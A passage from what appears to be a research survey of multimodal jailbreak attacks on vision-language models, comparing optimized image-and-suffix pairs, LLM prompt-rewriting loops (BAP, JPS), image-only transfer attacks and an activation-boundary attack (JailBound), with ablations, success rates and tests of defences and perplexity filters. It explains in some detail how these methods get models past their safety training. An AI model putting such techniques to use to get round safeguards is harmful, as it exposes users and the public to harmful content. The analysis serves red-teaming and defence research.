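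### Results on the surrogate models

Wang and colleagues compared the pair with a GCG suffix and a VAJM image on two models, optimizing each attack on the model it was tested on. They averaged the results over three draws of 100 held-out AdvBench requests.

| Model | Attack | Suffix length | ASR, keyword judge | ASR, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | GCG | 20 tokens | 92% | 75% |
| LLaVA-7B | VAJM | No suffix | 56% | 46% |
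| LLaVA-7B | Alternating pair | 10 tokens | 88% | 80% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | GCG | 20 tokens | 88% | 77% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | VAJM | No suffix | 90% | 66% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | Alternating pair | 10 tokens | 95% | 85% |

On LLaVA-7B, GCG leads by four points when a reply only has to avoid refusal phrases, but the optimized image-text pair leads by five when GPT-4 judges whether the reply fulfils the request. Many of GCG's apparent successes were therefore replies that neither refused nor helped. Wang and colleagues show examples in which a 20-token suffix obscured the request or made the model answer in another language. GPT-4's judgments are the better measure here, and under them the pair beats both single-input attacks on both models.

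The lead over GCG is modest, however, at 5 points on LLaVA-7B and 8 on MiniGPT-v2. Treating the three draws as 300 separate requests gives standard errors of about 3.4 and 3.2 points for these gaps, so the leads are about 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors. The draws can overlap, so this calculation somewhat understates the standard errors. The variation between runs of the search is also unknown, as in the UMK experiments.

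The pair's advantage was larger when Wang and colleagues optimized each attack for a single request. On LLaVA-7B, GPT-4 judged 80% of attacks successful for the pair, 70% for the image and 50% for GCG. Surprisingly, GCG did worse with a separate suffix for each request than with one universal suffix, which reached 75%. A suffix made for one request only has to produce one particular opening, and may do so without making the model likely to continue the answer. Optimizing one suffix for 25 requests may rule out some of the suffixes that produce only the opening.

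### What each half contributes

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues left either the suffix or the image out of the optimization. The table compares these variants with the standalone attacks, all optimized on LLaVA-7B and scored by GPT-4.

| Attack | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-v2-7B | MiniGPT-4-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating pair | 80% | 55% | 64% |
| Without suffix optimization | 70% | 15% | 27% |
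| Without image optimization | 10% | 25% | 32% |
| GCG, 20 tokens | 75% | 50% | 59% |
| VAJM image | 46% | 45% | 58% |

The 10% for LLaVA-7B may be so far below GCG's 75% because the two attacks optimize text differently, although both optimize only text. The ablated version has half as many tokens, and Wang and colleagues note that longer GCG suffixes succeed more often. It also tests 128 candidates per step, compared with GCG's 512. Their description doesn't make clear whether they ran a new search without the image or removed the image from a finished pair. If they removed it, the suffix would be at a further disadvantage, because it was chosen to work with that image.

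Without its image, this attack scores 10% on LLaVA-7B, while the best text-only attack on that model scores 75%. The image-text pair scores 80%, so it beats text alone by 5 points. The 70-point drop when the image is removed shows only that the short suffix depends heavily on the image.

For the image, the ablation is a fairer comparison than VAJM, because VAJM has a different objective from the pair. With the pair's affirmative targets, the image alone reaches 70% on LLaVA-7B, so the suffix adds 10 points, whereas the comparison with VAJM would suggest 34. A suffix added a similar 7 to 9 points in UMK's ablation.

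On the other two models, the image with affirmative targets did much worse than the VAJM image, with 15% against 45% on MiniGPT-v2. It scored 90% there under the keyword judge, so the model rarely refused but also rarely gave a harmful answer. Images optimized for agreement had a similar weakness in the UMK experiments. Adding the suffix raised the MiniGPT-v2 rate from 15% to 55%, more than the sum of the rates for the image alone and the suffix alone. The image and suffix evidently strengthen each other on a new model, although the final pair still beats a standalone GCG suffix by only 5 points on each of the two models.

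### The test against separately made halves

Wang and colleagues also compared their pair, optimized with alternating updates, with a GCG suffix and a VAJM image optimized independently and submitted together. They made both pairs on MiniGPT-v2 and tested them on five other open models: LLaVA-7B, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP-7B, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniCPM-V2.5. The alternating pair did better under both judges. The paper shows the results in a chart and does not state the margins in the text.

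The UMK paper includes no such test. Here, however, the two pairs differ in more than whether the image and suffix were optimized together. The separately made image was optimized for VAJM's objective, the separately made suffix is twice as long, and neither was optimized with averaged gradients. Any of these could account for part of the gap. The long suffix alone may have spoiled some replies, as it did in the examples above.

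A closer test would optimize an image and a 10-token suffix separately, with affirmative targets and averaging for both, and then combine them. If the variants in the ablation came from fresh searches, they are close to the image and suffix this test needs, but Wang and colleagues do not report results for the two combined.

### Transfer to other open models

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues optimized each attack on LLaVA-7B or MiniGPT-v2-7B and then used it unchanged on other models. The table shows success rates as judged by GPT-4.

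| Target model | GCG from LLaVA | VAJM from LLaVA | Pair from LLaVA | GCG from MiniGPT-v2 | VAJM from MiniGPT-v2 | Pair from MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 59% | 58% | 64% | 31% | 38% | 47% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55% | 55% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 57% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 60% | 47% | 63% | 42% | 26% | 66% |
| LLaVA-13B | 10% | 24% | 46% | 12% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 30% | 26% | 47% | 34% | 24% | 43% |
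| Yi-VL-6B | 37% | 37% | 40% | 40% | 66% | 80% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 66% | 64% | 73% | 60% | 65% | 82% |
| MiniCPM-V2.5-8B | 35% | 37% | 42% | 40% | 30% | 48% |
| CogVLM-17B | 38% | 34% | 40% | 42% | 30% | 74% |

The pair leads in every row, whichever surrogate it came from. Its margin over the better single-input attack ranges from 2 points with the LLaVA pair to 32 points with the MiniGPT-v2 pair, both on CogVLM. The consistent lead across models is stronger evidence than any single gap, but the table covers only two pairs.

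By the keyword judge, GCG beats the pair in 6 of these 18 comparisons. Its largest lead is on LLaVA-13B, where the GCG suffix from MiniGPT-v2 avoided a refusal on 73% of requests and the pair on 52%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the suffix drew a harmful answer on 12% of requests and the pair on 41%. The pair's losses therefore reflect how often the model refused, not how often it gave the harmful answer.

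The transfer tables don't include results for unattacked requests, so they don't show how much of each rate the attack caused. On both InstructBLIP models, every attack scored at least 99% when judged by keywords, which suggests that these models rarely refuse anything. The MiniGPT-4 results are also doubtful. In the UMK experiments, a larger version of the model complied with 37% of AdvBench requests without any attack, and attacks transferred from MiniGPT-v2 reached only 31% to 47% on the smaller one. The differences between attacks are still informative, but the rates may exaggerate how well the attacks transfer.

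Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. Their results on the 34-billion-parameter version of Yi-VL support this, since every attack was less effective there, although the image-text pair still worked best. The pattern is less regular in the table. The larger LLaVA was harder to attack than the smaller one, but the larger InstructBLIP was slightly easier, and CogVLM, the largest model listed, had one of the highest attack success rates. These models also differ in safety training, which may matter more than size.

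Their only test on a closed model used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The prompts also included worked examples, which were harmful requests from the training set with answers. With one to three examples, the pair succeeded on 2% to 4% of requests, GCG on 2% to 3% and the VAJM image on none, as judged by GPT-4. The examples can help an attacker considerably. On MiniCPM-V2.6, an open model, going from one example to three raised the pair's success rate from 40% to 88%. Without the examples, the pair would therefore probably have done no better on GPT-4o.

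### Image-only attacks on newer models

More recent work on transfer has mostly optimized the image alone. UltraBreak, the attack that Cui and colleagues compared with UMK, randomly rotates, moves and resizes the image during optimization and penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These constraints favour large, letter-like shapes over fine noise. The loss rewards replies close in meaning to the target, even if they use different words. The attacker also adds the same written instruction to every request, without optimizing it.

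An UltraBreak image optimized on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded on an average of 52.2% of AdvBench requests across five other open models, compared with 6.0% for plain requests and 5.2% for a UMK pair. Good transfer between small open models evidently does not require a second optimized input. UltraBreak was much less effective on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it did not clearly beat plain requests.

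FORCE more directly addresses the narrow low-loss regions that Lin and colleagues found. It searches for images whose neighbours also work and reduces the influence of fine, high-frequency detail. On GPT-5 it succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests, even though Lin and colleagues allowed up to 100 different images per request.

Two papers from 2026 report much higher success rates on closed models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from two successful images and optimize a curve between them until every image along it also has a low loss. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from such a curve worked, compared with 12 of 21 from a straight blend of the two endpoints. To transfer the attack to other models, they train small classifiers to predict whether a target model will refuse an image and whether its reply will be harmful, and use these predictions to guide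 the curve.

*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses only CLIP in its search. The attack, TA-SPA, takes a picture related to the request and changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 to bring CLIP's representation of the picture closer to the meaning of the request.

| Image-only attack | Closed model | ASR | Plain requests | Joint pair |
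|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | GPT-5 | 26% | 24% | 24% (UMK) |
| UltraBreak | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 30% | 16% (UMK) |
| FORCE | GPT-5 | 1–3% | Not reported | Not tested |
| TA-SPA | GPT-4o | 52.3% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | GPT-5.6 | 41.9% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | Not reported | Not tested |

The rates in the table are not comparable across studies, because the requests, judges and targets differ. For example, TA-SPA reached 52.3% on GPT-4o, compared with 2% to 4% for the alternating pair, but Li and colleagues used a different set of requests, MM-SafetyBench. Even Niu and colleagues' older image attack reached 38.0% on GPT-4o with those requests, so much of the difference between the two studies must come from the test.

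The picture itself may also account for much of TA-SPA's success. On MiniGPT-4, Li and colleagues measured 45% success with the related picture before any optimization, 46% after adding random noise, and 60% after adding the optimized changes. They report no such control for GPT-4o, so the optimization may account for only a small part of the 52.3%.

Jailbreak Connectivity is the strongest evidence that optimized images can affect recent closed models. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in September and October 2026 with GPT-6 as the judge. They did not measure plain requests on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on three open models plain requests succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. Some of the categories are hard to interpret. Attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded 59.8% of the time for financial advice and 56.1% for legal opinions, topics that Cui and colleagues excluded from one of their test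 sets because it is debatable whether the answers are harmful. These categories don't explain the whole result, though, because the rate for fraud was also 50.2%.

The results for FORCE are another reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues found that it transferred to two open models at 66.1% and 74.6%, only about 4 points behind their own attack. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it had reached just 2% on Llama 3.2 and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL for one set of requests. Zhang and colleagues did not try FORCE on the closed models, so it is hard to tell how much of their success there comes from the new method rather than the test conditions.

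None of these studies tested the alternating pair. The only jointly optimized pair they tested was UMK, which did no better than plain requests when Cui and colleagues tried it on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the studies tested a joint pair on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Image-only attacks therefore have better published results on recent closed models, but no direct comparison shows that they would beat a joint attack built with the same transfer techniques.

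### Whether a shorter suffix is harder to detect

Wang and colleagues argue that the image makes the attack harder to detect because it allows a shorter suffix. Their argument is based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. GCG suffixes are close to gibberish and have high perplexity, so a filter can block prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold.

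Shortening the suffix lowers the prompt's average negative log-probability per token, and therefore its perplexity. Suppose a 20-token request averages 3 per token and gibberish averages 9. The request alone has a perplexity of $e^3 \approx 20$. Adding a 20-token gibberish suffix raises the average to 6 and the perplexity to about 400, while a 10-token suffix raises them to 5 and about 150. In this example, the prompt with the shorter suffix would pass some filters that stop the longer one, but it would still be far more unusual than the request alone.

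The advantage disappears if the filter examines the prompt in stretches of ten tokens, because each suffix contains a stretch that averages 9 and the filter would catch both. A defender could also inspect the image, since Wang and colleagues put no limit on how far its pixels could differ from those of an ordinary picture.

Wang and colleagues report neither the perplexity of their prompts nor the result of running them through a filter, so the claim that the pair is harder to detect remains a hypothesis. They could have tested it fairly easily, because they also made a version of the pair with a 20-token suffix for their experiments on Yi-VL-34B.

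## Optimized images with rewritten prompts: BAP and JPS

Filters can easily detect a gibberish suffix, and the suffix may not work on a second model. An attacker can avoid both problems by having another language model write the text prompt in ordinary sentences, as in BAP (2024) and JPS (2025). PGD still optimizes the image, but instead of a program testing token swaps, a language model reads the target's replies, works out why they fell short and revises the prompt. The text search therefore needs only the target's outputs, while the image search still needs its gradients.

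A rewritten prompt can do more than a 20-token suffix, because it can put the request in a different context or specify what the answer should contain. Language models can also jailbreak other models by rewriting requests, without using an image. An attack that combines an optimized image with a rewritten prompt therefore has to outperform rewriting alone to show that the image helps.

### One image, and a new prompt for each request

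*Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the image first. A language model writes a small set of sentences, some expressing willingness to help and others ruling out refusal. With the text input empty, 3,000 steps of PGD then change a photograph of a panda, by at most 32/255 per colour value, into an image $x^*$ that makes these sentences more probable. The search differs from VAJM's only in its sentences, which are agreeable rather than insulting. Because its sentences mention no particular request, the attacker can reuse the image for any request.

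The text search begins with the request $q$ in its original wording, so $s_0 = q$. The target $f$ answers it with the image in place, and ChatGPT judges whether the reply carries out the harmful intent. If it does not, ChatGPT receives the intent, the last prompt and the reply, reasons step by step about the failure, and writes a new prompt:

$$s_{i+1} = M\big(q, \, s_i, \, f(x^*, s_i)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the rewriting model. The loop stops at the first success or after five rewrites.

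This sequential attack uses the same image for every request but needs a separate text search for each one, so only the image is universal.

### What the baselines leave out

Ying and colleagues tested BAP on requests from MM-SafetyBench, supplemented with AdvBench requests sorted into the same 13 categories. On the Vicuna-7B version of MiniGPT-4, BAP's average ASR was 68.17%, compared with 37.41% for plain requests and 47.76% for an attack by Liu and colleagues, the better of two baselines. Liu and colleagues' attack shows the model a picture that relates to the request and has words added to it. The other baseline was VAJM, with a separate image for each category.

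These averages combine two kinds of category, which Ying and colleagues judged by different criteria. In eight categories, such as fraud, hate speech and malicious software, the judge checked for illegal or unethical content. In the other five, plain requests already succeeded 83% to 92% of the time. For legal, financial and health advice, the main criterion was whether the reply contained a disclaimer or warning, and for political lobbying and government decisions it was whether the reply avoided politics. The table gives a separate average for the first eight, calculated from the published category rates.

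| Model | Categories | Plain requests | VAJM image | Related picture | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | All 13 | 37.4% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 68.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 8 harmful | 5.3% | 15.6% | 20.4% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 13 | 42.8% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8 harmful | 15.2% | 44.2% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | All 13 | 38.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
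| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 8 harmful | 6.3% | 30.4% | 45.6% | 53.0% |

The published average for the related picture on LLaVA is 69.21%, but its category rates average 73.45%. This report uses the second figure, which makes BAP's lead on LLaVA about 6 points rather than 10. BAP's lead on the eight harmful categories ranges from 7 points on InstructBLIP to 33 on MiniGPT-4.

Neither baseline rewrites the request, so the comparison favours BAP in two ways. BAP can change the text as well as the image, and it gets up to six attempts per request, one with the original wording and up to five with rewrites. Extra attempts alone can raise a success rate considerably. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed about 47% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$.

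The same automatic judge also determines when to stop and whether the attack succeeded, so any failed replies it wrongly accepts raise BAP's measured success rate. A judge that wrongly accepts 3% of failed replies would accept at least one of six failed replies about 17% of the time. Ying and colleagues had three volunteers check the replies without seeing the adversarial prompts, which makes a large error less likely, but they do not report how often the volunteers disagreed with the judge.

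They also took baseline images made for illegal activity or hate speech and used them with requests from all the other categories. Average success on MiniGPT-4 fell to between 31.7% and 35.0%, below the rate for plain requests. This shows that an image made for one subject can distract the model from another. But it is a weak test of attack strength, because Liu and colleagues' attack depends on a picture that matches the request.

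### Rewriting does most of the work in BAP

The appendix ablations come closer to the missing text-only baseline. For three categories on MiniGPT-4, Ying and colleagues kept the prompt rewriting but replaced the optimized image with the original panda photograph.

| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Illegal activity | Physical harm | Legal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.1% | 8.7% | 83.2% |
| Related picture | 19.3% | 33.0% | 88.1% |
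| Rewriting with an ordinary panda photograph | 47.8% | 41.6% | 85.9% |
| BAP | 59.0% | 56.5% | 89.4% |

Rewritten prompts paired with an ordinary photograph beat the best image baseline in both clearly harmful categories. If the main comparison had included this setup, BAP's lead would have been 11 points instead of 40 on illegal activity, and 15 instead of 24 on physical harm. The optimized image still helps, but most of BAP's apparent advantage over earlier attacks comes from using ChatGPT to rewrite the request.

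Removing the rewriting and keeping the image had a larger effect, reducing the success rate by up to 49.5%. Replacing words with synonyms improved somewhat on the original wording, but not reliably. Rewriting in response to failed replies worked better, especially when ChatGPT reasoned about the failure first. The first rewrite brought the largest gain, and success levelled off after about five rewrites.

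It is less clear that the image needs gradient optimization. In a small test with two sets of ten requests, rewritten prompts succeeded 30% to 40% of the time with a blank picture, a noisy one or the panda, and 50% to 60% with either an ordinary picture of the subject or the optimized image. Each request counts for ten percentage points, so the test is too small to distinguish the last two. However, the optimized image works across subjects, while an ordinary picture has to match the request.

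The choice of target sentences also matters. Ying and colleagues optimized images for two other sets of sentences, taken from known text jailbreaks. With rewritten prompts, these images scored between 39.6% and 45.2% on illegal activity and physical harm, about the same as the unaltered panda. The researchers attribute the low scores to the more complicated meaning of those sentences. The image in BAP evidently helps only if its target is simple enough for PGD to reach.

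BAP also transferred between the three open models, though less well to and from LLaVA. Ying and colleagues also tested it on 2023 and 2024 versions of Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot, using 50 requests from three categories. The average success rate was 22.5% lower than on open models that the attack had not been optimized against. They did not test the text separately on these models, so it is unknown how much the image contributed to the transferred successes.

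### Reusing BAP's images in PHANTOM

A request-independent image is useful for generating many attacks. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 47,524 adversarial image-text pairs for testing vision-language models, and they generated 13,070 of these with BAP. They shortened the image search to about 200 PGD steps, with eight affirmative sentences as targets, and had a small Qwen model with its refusals removed rewrite each request up to five times.

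BAP was much slower than the other attacks they considered, but they kept it because an image optimized once can be combined with other requests to make new attacks. They add that some of these combinations may have to be discarded, but they do not report how many fail.

They also ran a fixed set of 1,100 BAP pairs, made on open models, against closed models available by mid-2026. Success rates ranged from 7.9% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.1% on GPT-5.5. These are higher than the rates for most of the optimized image-suffix pairs tested on closed models, but the experiment has no results for plain requests, the rewritten text alone or the image alone. The readable text probably accounts for much of this transfer, because it doesn't depend on a particular model's weights and it contributed more than the image did on MiniGPT-4.

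Gallivanone and colleagues caution that recent models rarely give a full, direct answer to a harmful request. The harmful content their automatic judge flagged was mostly inside longer replies that also contained harmless material. On the same models, attacks that put the request in the picture as text were often far more successful than BAP. One of them, CS-DJ, splits the request into parts, puts the text of each part in a picture and adds unrelated pictures as a distraction. Its success rate was 77.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.2% on GPT-5.5, without optimizing any pixels.

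### JPS revises one prompt for all requests

In JPS, the attack by Chen and colleagues, the image is meant to stop the model from refusing, and the text, called a steering prompt, is meant to make the answer relevant and substantive. Unlike BAP, JPS uses the same text for every request, so both the image and the text are universal.

The search starts with an image optimized without a steering prompt. Each round then proceeds as follows:

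1. The target answers every training request with the current image and steering prompt.
2. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 10 and comments on its faults.
3. A second call to the same language model summarizes the faults that many replies share.
4. A third call revises the steering prompt in light of the summary.
5. PGD adjusts the image with the new steering prompt in place.

Steps 2 to 4 run twice, once to keep the answer on topic and once to make it more harmful. The steering prompt combines the two results. Like averaging the loss in a GCG search, summarizing across requests favours text that works in general. Chen and colleagues ran five rounds on a subset of AdvBench, with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in all three roles.

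JPS also makes the image search easier by adding a fixed instruction to begin the reply with the affirmative target. A gradient search is slow when its target is very improbable, and the instruction makes the target more probable before PGD has changed any pixels. The image search converged in about 20 steps with the instruction, but none of the three models began its replies with the target in the same number of epochs when the instruction was removed.

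The test was stricter than BAP's in one respect. Chen and colleagues took the requests from HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench, which they hadn't used in the search, and judged the replies with different models from the one that scored replies during the search. An improvement in the test therefore can't come simply from tuning the attack to the model that guided the search.

### The division of work depends on the model

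JPS succeeded on at least 89.5% of HarmBench's 200 requests for each of the three models. Two ablations show that the image and the text contribute very differently.

| Attack, ASR on HarmBench | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no image | 6.0% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Steering prompt without the optimized image | 18.5% | 42.5% | 96.5% |
| Optimized image without the steering prompt | 80.5% | 81.0% | 84.0% |
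| JPS | 93.5% | 89.5% | 98.0% |

On InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024, the image accounts for most of the ASR, and adding the steering prompt raises it by 13 and 8.5 points, respectively. With 200 requests, these gains are about 3.9 and 2.4 standard errors if the results are treated as independent. On MiniGPT-4, the steering prompt succeeds almost every time without the image. Adding the image raises the ASR by 1.5 points, or three requests, which is less than one standard error.

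Chen and colleagues conclude that the image is essential for getting past refusals. The results support this for InternVL2, but for MiniGPT-4 a forceful prompt is evidently enough. A study that tested only MiniGPT-4 could easily have credited the image and prompt together for a success that was due to the prompt alone.

The ablation without the steering prompt is more informative about single-input attacks than the other one. Its rates are identical to those for the image before the first round, so its image was optimized without the steering prompt. This is nearly an image-only attack, but the search for the image included the fixed instruction about the opening. Chen and colleagues do not test that instruction alone.

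The steering prompt, by contrast, appears to come from the finished image-prompt pair, so its 18.5% on InternVL2 is a poor estimate of what a text-only search can achieve. PAIR, a text-only attack in which two language models refine the prompt, reached 60.5% on InternVL2 in the same experiments. JPS outperforms the better single-input attack on each model by 13, 8.5 and 1.5 points.

Most of the benefit of combining the two inputs appears in the first round:

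| Model | Before the first round | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 80.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81.0% | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 84.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The next four rounds add 1 point on InternVL2 and 2 on MiniGPT-4, and lose 2.5 on Qwen2-VL. These changes represent only two to five requests and could be chance, so there is little evidence that repeated alternation helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that later rounds may overfit the image to some of the training requests.

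The first round changes both the steering prompt and the image, and the published results don't separate the two effects. Testing the initial image with the revised prompt would show whether the image needed further adjustment. If that combination already scored about 92% on InternVL2, BAP's sequential schedule would have been enough. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the image with a prompt developed without it, so the results don't isolate the effect of joint optimization.

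The three-role system made a modest difference. Replacing it with a single model that directly revises the prompt lowered the ASR by 5 points on InternVL2 and 1.5 points on MiniGPT-4, and left it unchanged on Qwen2-VL.

*VERA-V* (2025), a paper on another attack, reports that an attempt to reproduce JPS as a baseline failed because the JPS code needed a very large amount of memory and contained several implementation errors.

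### Counting replies that fulfil the request

A reply can be harmful without being what the attacker asked for. Chen and colleagues paired AdvBench requests with replies that did not match them. Llama Guard 3 still counted 98% of these as successes, and HarmBench's classifier counted 62%. The 62% figure matters for the results above because the same classifier produced the HarmBench success rates.

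Their alternative is the Malicious Intent Fulfillment Rate (MIFR). A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, identifies what the requester wants. It then checks whether the reply addresses that directly with specific, substantial and feasible content, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A disclaimer at the end doesn't disqualify an otherwise useful reply.

The paper defines the denominator in two incompatible ways. Let $N$ be the number of test requests, $S$ the number of replies that count as successes for the ASR, and $F$ the number that the MIFR judge accepts. The formal definition and the description of the experiments are, respectively,

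$$\mathrm{MIFR} = \frac{F}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{MIFR} = \frac{F}{S}$$

The two formulas can give very different results. If 100 of 200 replies are successes and 80 of those fulfil the request, the first gives 40% and the second 80%.

The published numbers fit only the first, where the denominator is all requests. On InternVL2, plain requests have an ASR of 6.0% and an MIFR of 6.5%. The ASR corresponds to 12 successes out of 200 requests, and 6.5% of 12 is less than one reply, whereas 6.5% of 200 is exactly 13. Since 13 is more than 12, the MIFR judge must also have accepted at least one reply that didn't count as a success for the ASR. The two rates therefore have the same denominator and can be compared directly.

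On this reading, the results give limited support to the planned division of labour. If the steering prompt mainly improved the quality of answers, adding it should raise the MIFR more than the ASR.

| Model | Steering prompt | ASR | MIFR | MIFR divided by ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | Absent | 80.5% | 74.0% | 0.92 |
| InternVL2 | Present | 93.5% | 86.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-VL | Absent | 81.0% | 74.5% | 0.92 |
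| Qwen2-VL | Present | 89.5% | 76.5% | 0.85 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Absent | 84.0% | 75.5% | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Present | 98.0% | 83.0% | 0.85 |

The steering prompt raises the MIFR on every model, but the ratio barely changes on InternVL2 and falls on the other two, so the prompt seems to help mainly by producing more successes of any kind. However, the additional successes may come from harder requests, in which case the ratio could fall even if the prompt improved individual replies. Comparing replies to the same requests with and without the prompt would settle this.

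On MiniGPT-4, the optimized image does not raise the steering prompt's MIFR, which is 83.5% without it and 83.0% with it.

### UMK against a text-only attack

Chen and colleagues also ran a rare test of UMK on models other than MiniGPT-4. They followed the original procedure to optimize a new image and suffix on each model, rather than transferring an existing pair, so the test assumes full access to the target.

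| Attack on HarmBench, ASR / MIFR | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM (image) | 9.0% / 10.5% | 24.0% / 24.5% | 60.0% / 59.5% |
| PAIR (text) | 60.5% / 52.0% | 51.5% / 43.5% | 60.0% / 57.0% |
| UMK (image and suffix) | 44.5% / 37.5% | 48.5% / 40.0% | 85.0% / 74.0% |
| BAP variant (image and rewriting) | 55.5% / 38.5% | 59.0% / 37.0% | 61.0% / 39.0% |
| JPS (image and steering prompt) | 93.5% / 86.5% | 89.5% / 76.5% | 98.0% / 83.0% |

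UMK beats PAIR by 25 points on MiniGPT-4, the model UMK's inventors used. It loses by 16 points on InternVL2 and by 3 on Qwen2-VL, though a 3-point difference is too small to be conclusive with 200 requests. PAIR needs no gradients, so an attacker with full access to the weights gained nothing by choosing UMK on these two models. UMK scored 96% in its original test, but the only text-only attack it was compared with was a weak GCG suffix, so that result evidently doesn't show that an optimized image-text pair generally beats a good text attack.

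PAIR has an advantage over UMK because it develops a separate prompt for each request, while UMK uses one image-text pair for all of them. But JPS is also universal, and it beats PAIR by 33 to 38 points on all three models. A universal image-text pair can therefore be stronger than request-by-request rewriting if its text is readable and its image works well on the model.

The MM-SafetyBench results seem to contradict the UMK result on ASR but not on MIFR. UMK has an ASR of 79.4% on InternVL2 and 78.2% on Qwen2-VL, compared with 60.4% and 58.3% for PAIR. But UMK's MIFR is only 38.6% and 42.1%, while PAIR's is 54.4% and 54.3%. About half of UMK's successes on these models gave the requester little of use. Liu and colleagues' related pictures, which involve no gradient search, had a higher MIFR than either method, at 64.2% and 70.1%.

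The BAP results in this test are weak evidence about the attack that Ying and colleagues designed. The sentences BAP uses to optimize its image were not available, so Chen and colleagues used UMK's images instead, and they allowed three rewrites rather than five. The results do show that rewriting a prompt to disguise a request can also change the request, which is why this variant's MIFR on HarmBench is 17 to 22 points below its ASR. In one example, a request about spreading hateful conspiracy theories produced an explanation of why such stories spread and how to limit the damage.

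### A safety prompt defeats JPS on one model

Chen and colleagues tested JPS against two defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. AdaShield adds a safety prompt to the input, and ECSO adds a written description of the image.

| Defence, ASR on HarmBench | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| AdaShield | 93.5% | 90.0% | 19.5% |
| ECSO | 89.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |

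AdaShield had no effect on InternVL2 or Qwen2-VL but reduced the ASR on MiniGPT-4 to 19.5%, close to the 14.5% for plain requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to MiniGPT-4's simple design, in which a single projection layer connects the image encoder to the language model. They suggest that this single layer weakens the image signal, which then can't override a strong safety prompt.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablation, where the image without a steering prompt was at least as successful on MiniGPT-4 as on the other two models. A simpler account is that JPS relies on different inputs on different models. On MiniGPT-4, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the steering prompt, which a safety prompt directly contradicts. The image contributes most of the success on InternVL2, and added text may not weaken its effect. Testing AdaShield against the image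 and the steering prompt separately would distinguish the two explanations.

The result also shows that a success rate without a defence can reveal little about robustness. MiniGPT-4 was the easiest of the three models for JPS to attack, but adding one prompt made it by far the hardest. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the prompt also made the model refuse harmless requests, which would reduce the prompt's value as a defence. They also did not rerun the search with AdaShield in place, as an attacker who knew about the defence could do.

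## JailBound: pushing both inputs across an internal safety boundary

*JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets the model's internal activations, whereas UMK, the alternating pair and JPS all optimize the image to make particular words more probable, usually a compliant opening. It first estimates a boundary between the activations of inputs the model treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe, then optimizes an image and a suffix together to move a harmful request's activations to the safe side. Each request gets its own image and suffix, so the pair is not universal.

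### Estimating the boundary

Once a vision-language model has combined the image and text, the activations in each later layer depend on both. Song and colleagues call these activations the fused representation, $h$. At each layer they fit a logistic regression classifier, which estimates the probability that an input is unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

The fitted values are $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The boundary is the flat surface on which this probability is 50%. The vector $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$ is perpendicular to it and points toward the unsafe side. The distance from $h$ to the place where the probability equals a chosen value $P_0$ is

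$$\varepsilon = \frac{\left|\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - (w^{\top}h + b)\right|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Song and colleagues set $P_0$ to 0.3, a little past the boundary, and average $\varepsilon$ over their data. Each layer therefore has one direction and one distance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 such layers, so it has 28 classifiers.

*Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same classifier in a text-only attack. Its main attack edits the activations directly, which requires control of the running model. JailBound searches for an image and suffix that cause a similar shift, so the attacker needs the weights only for the search.

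### The three terms of the loss

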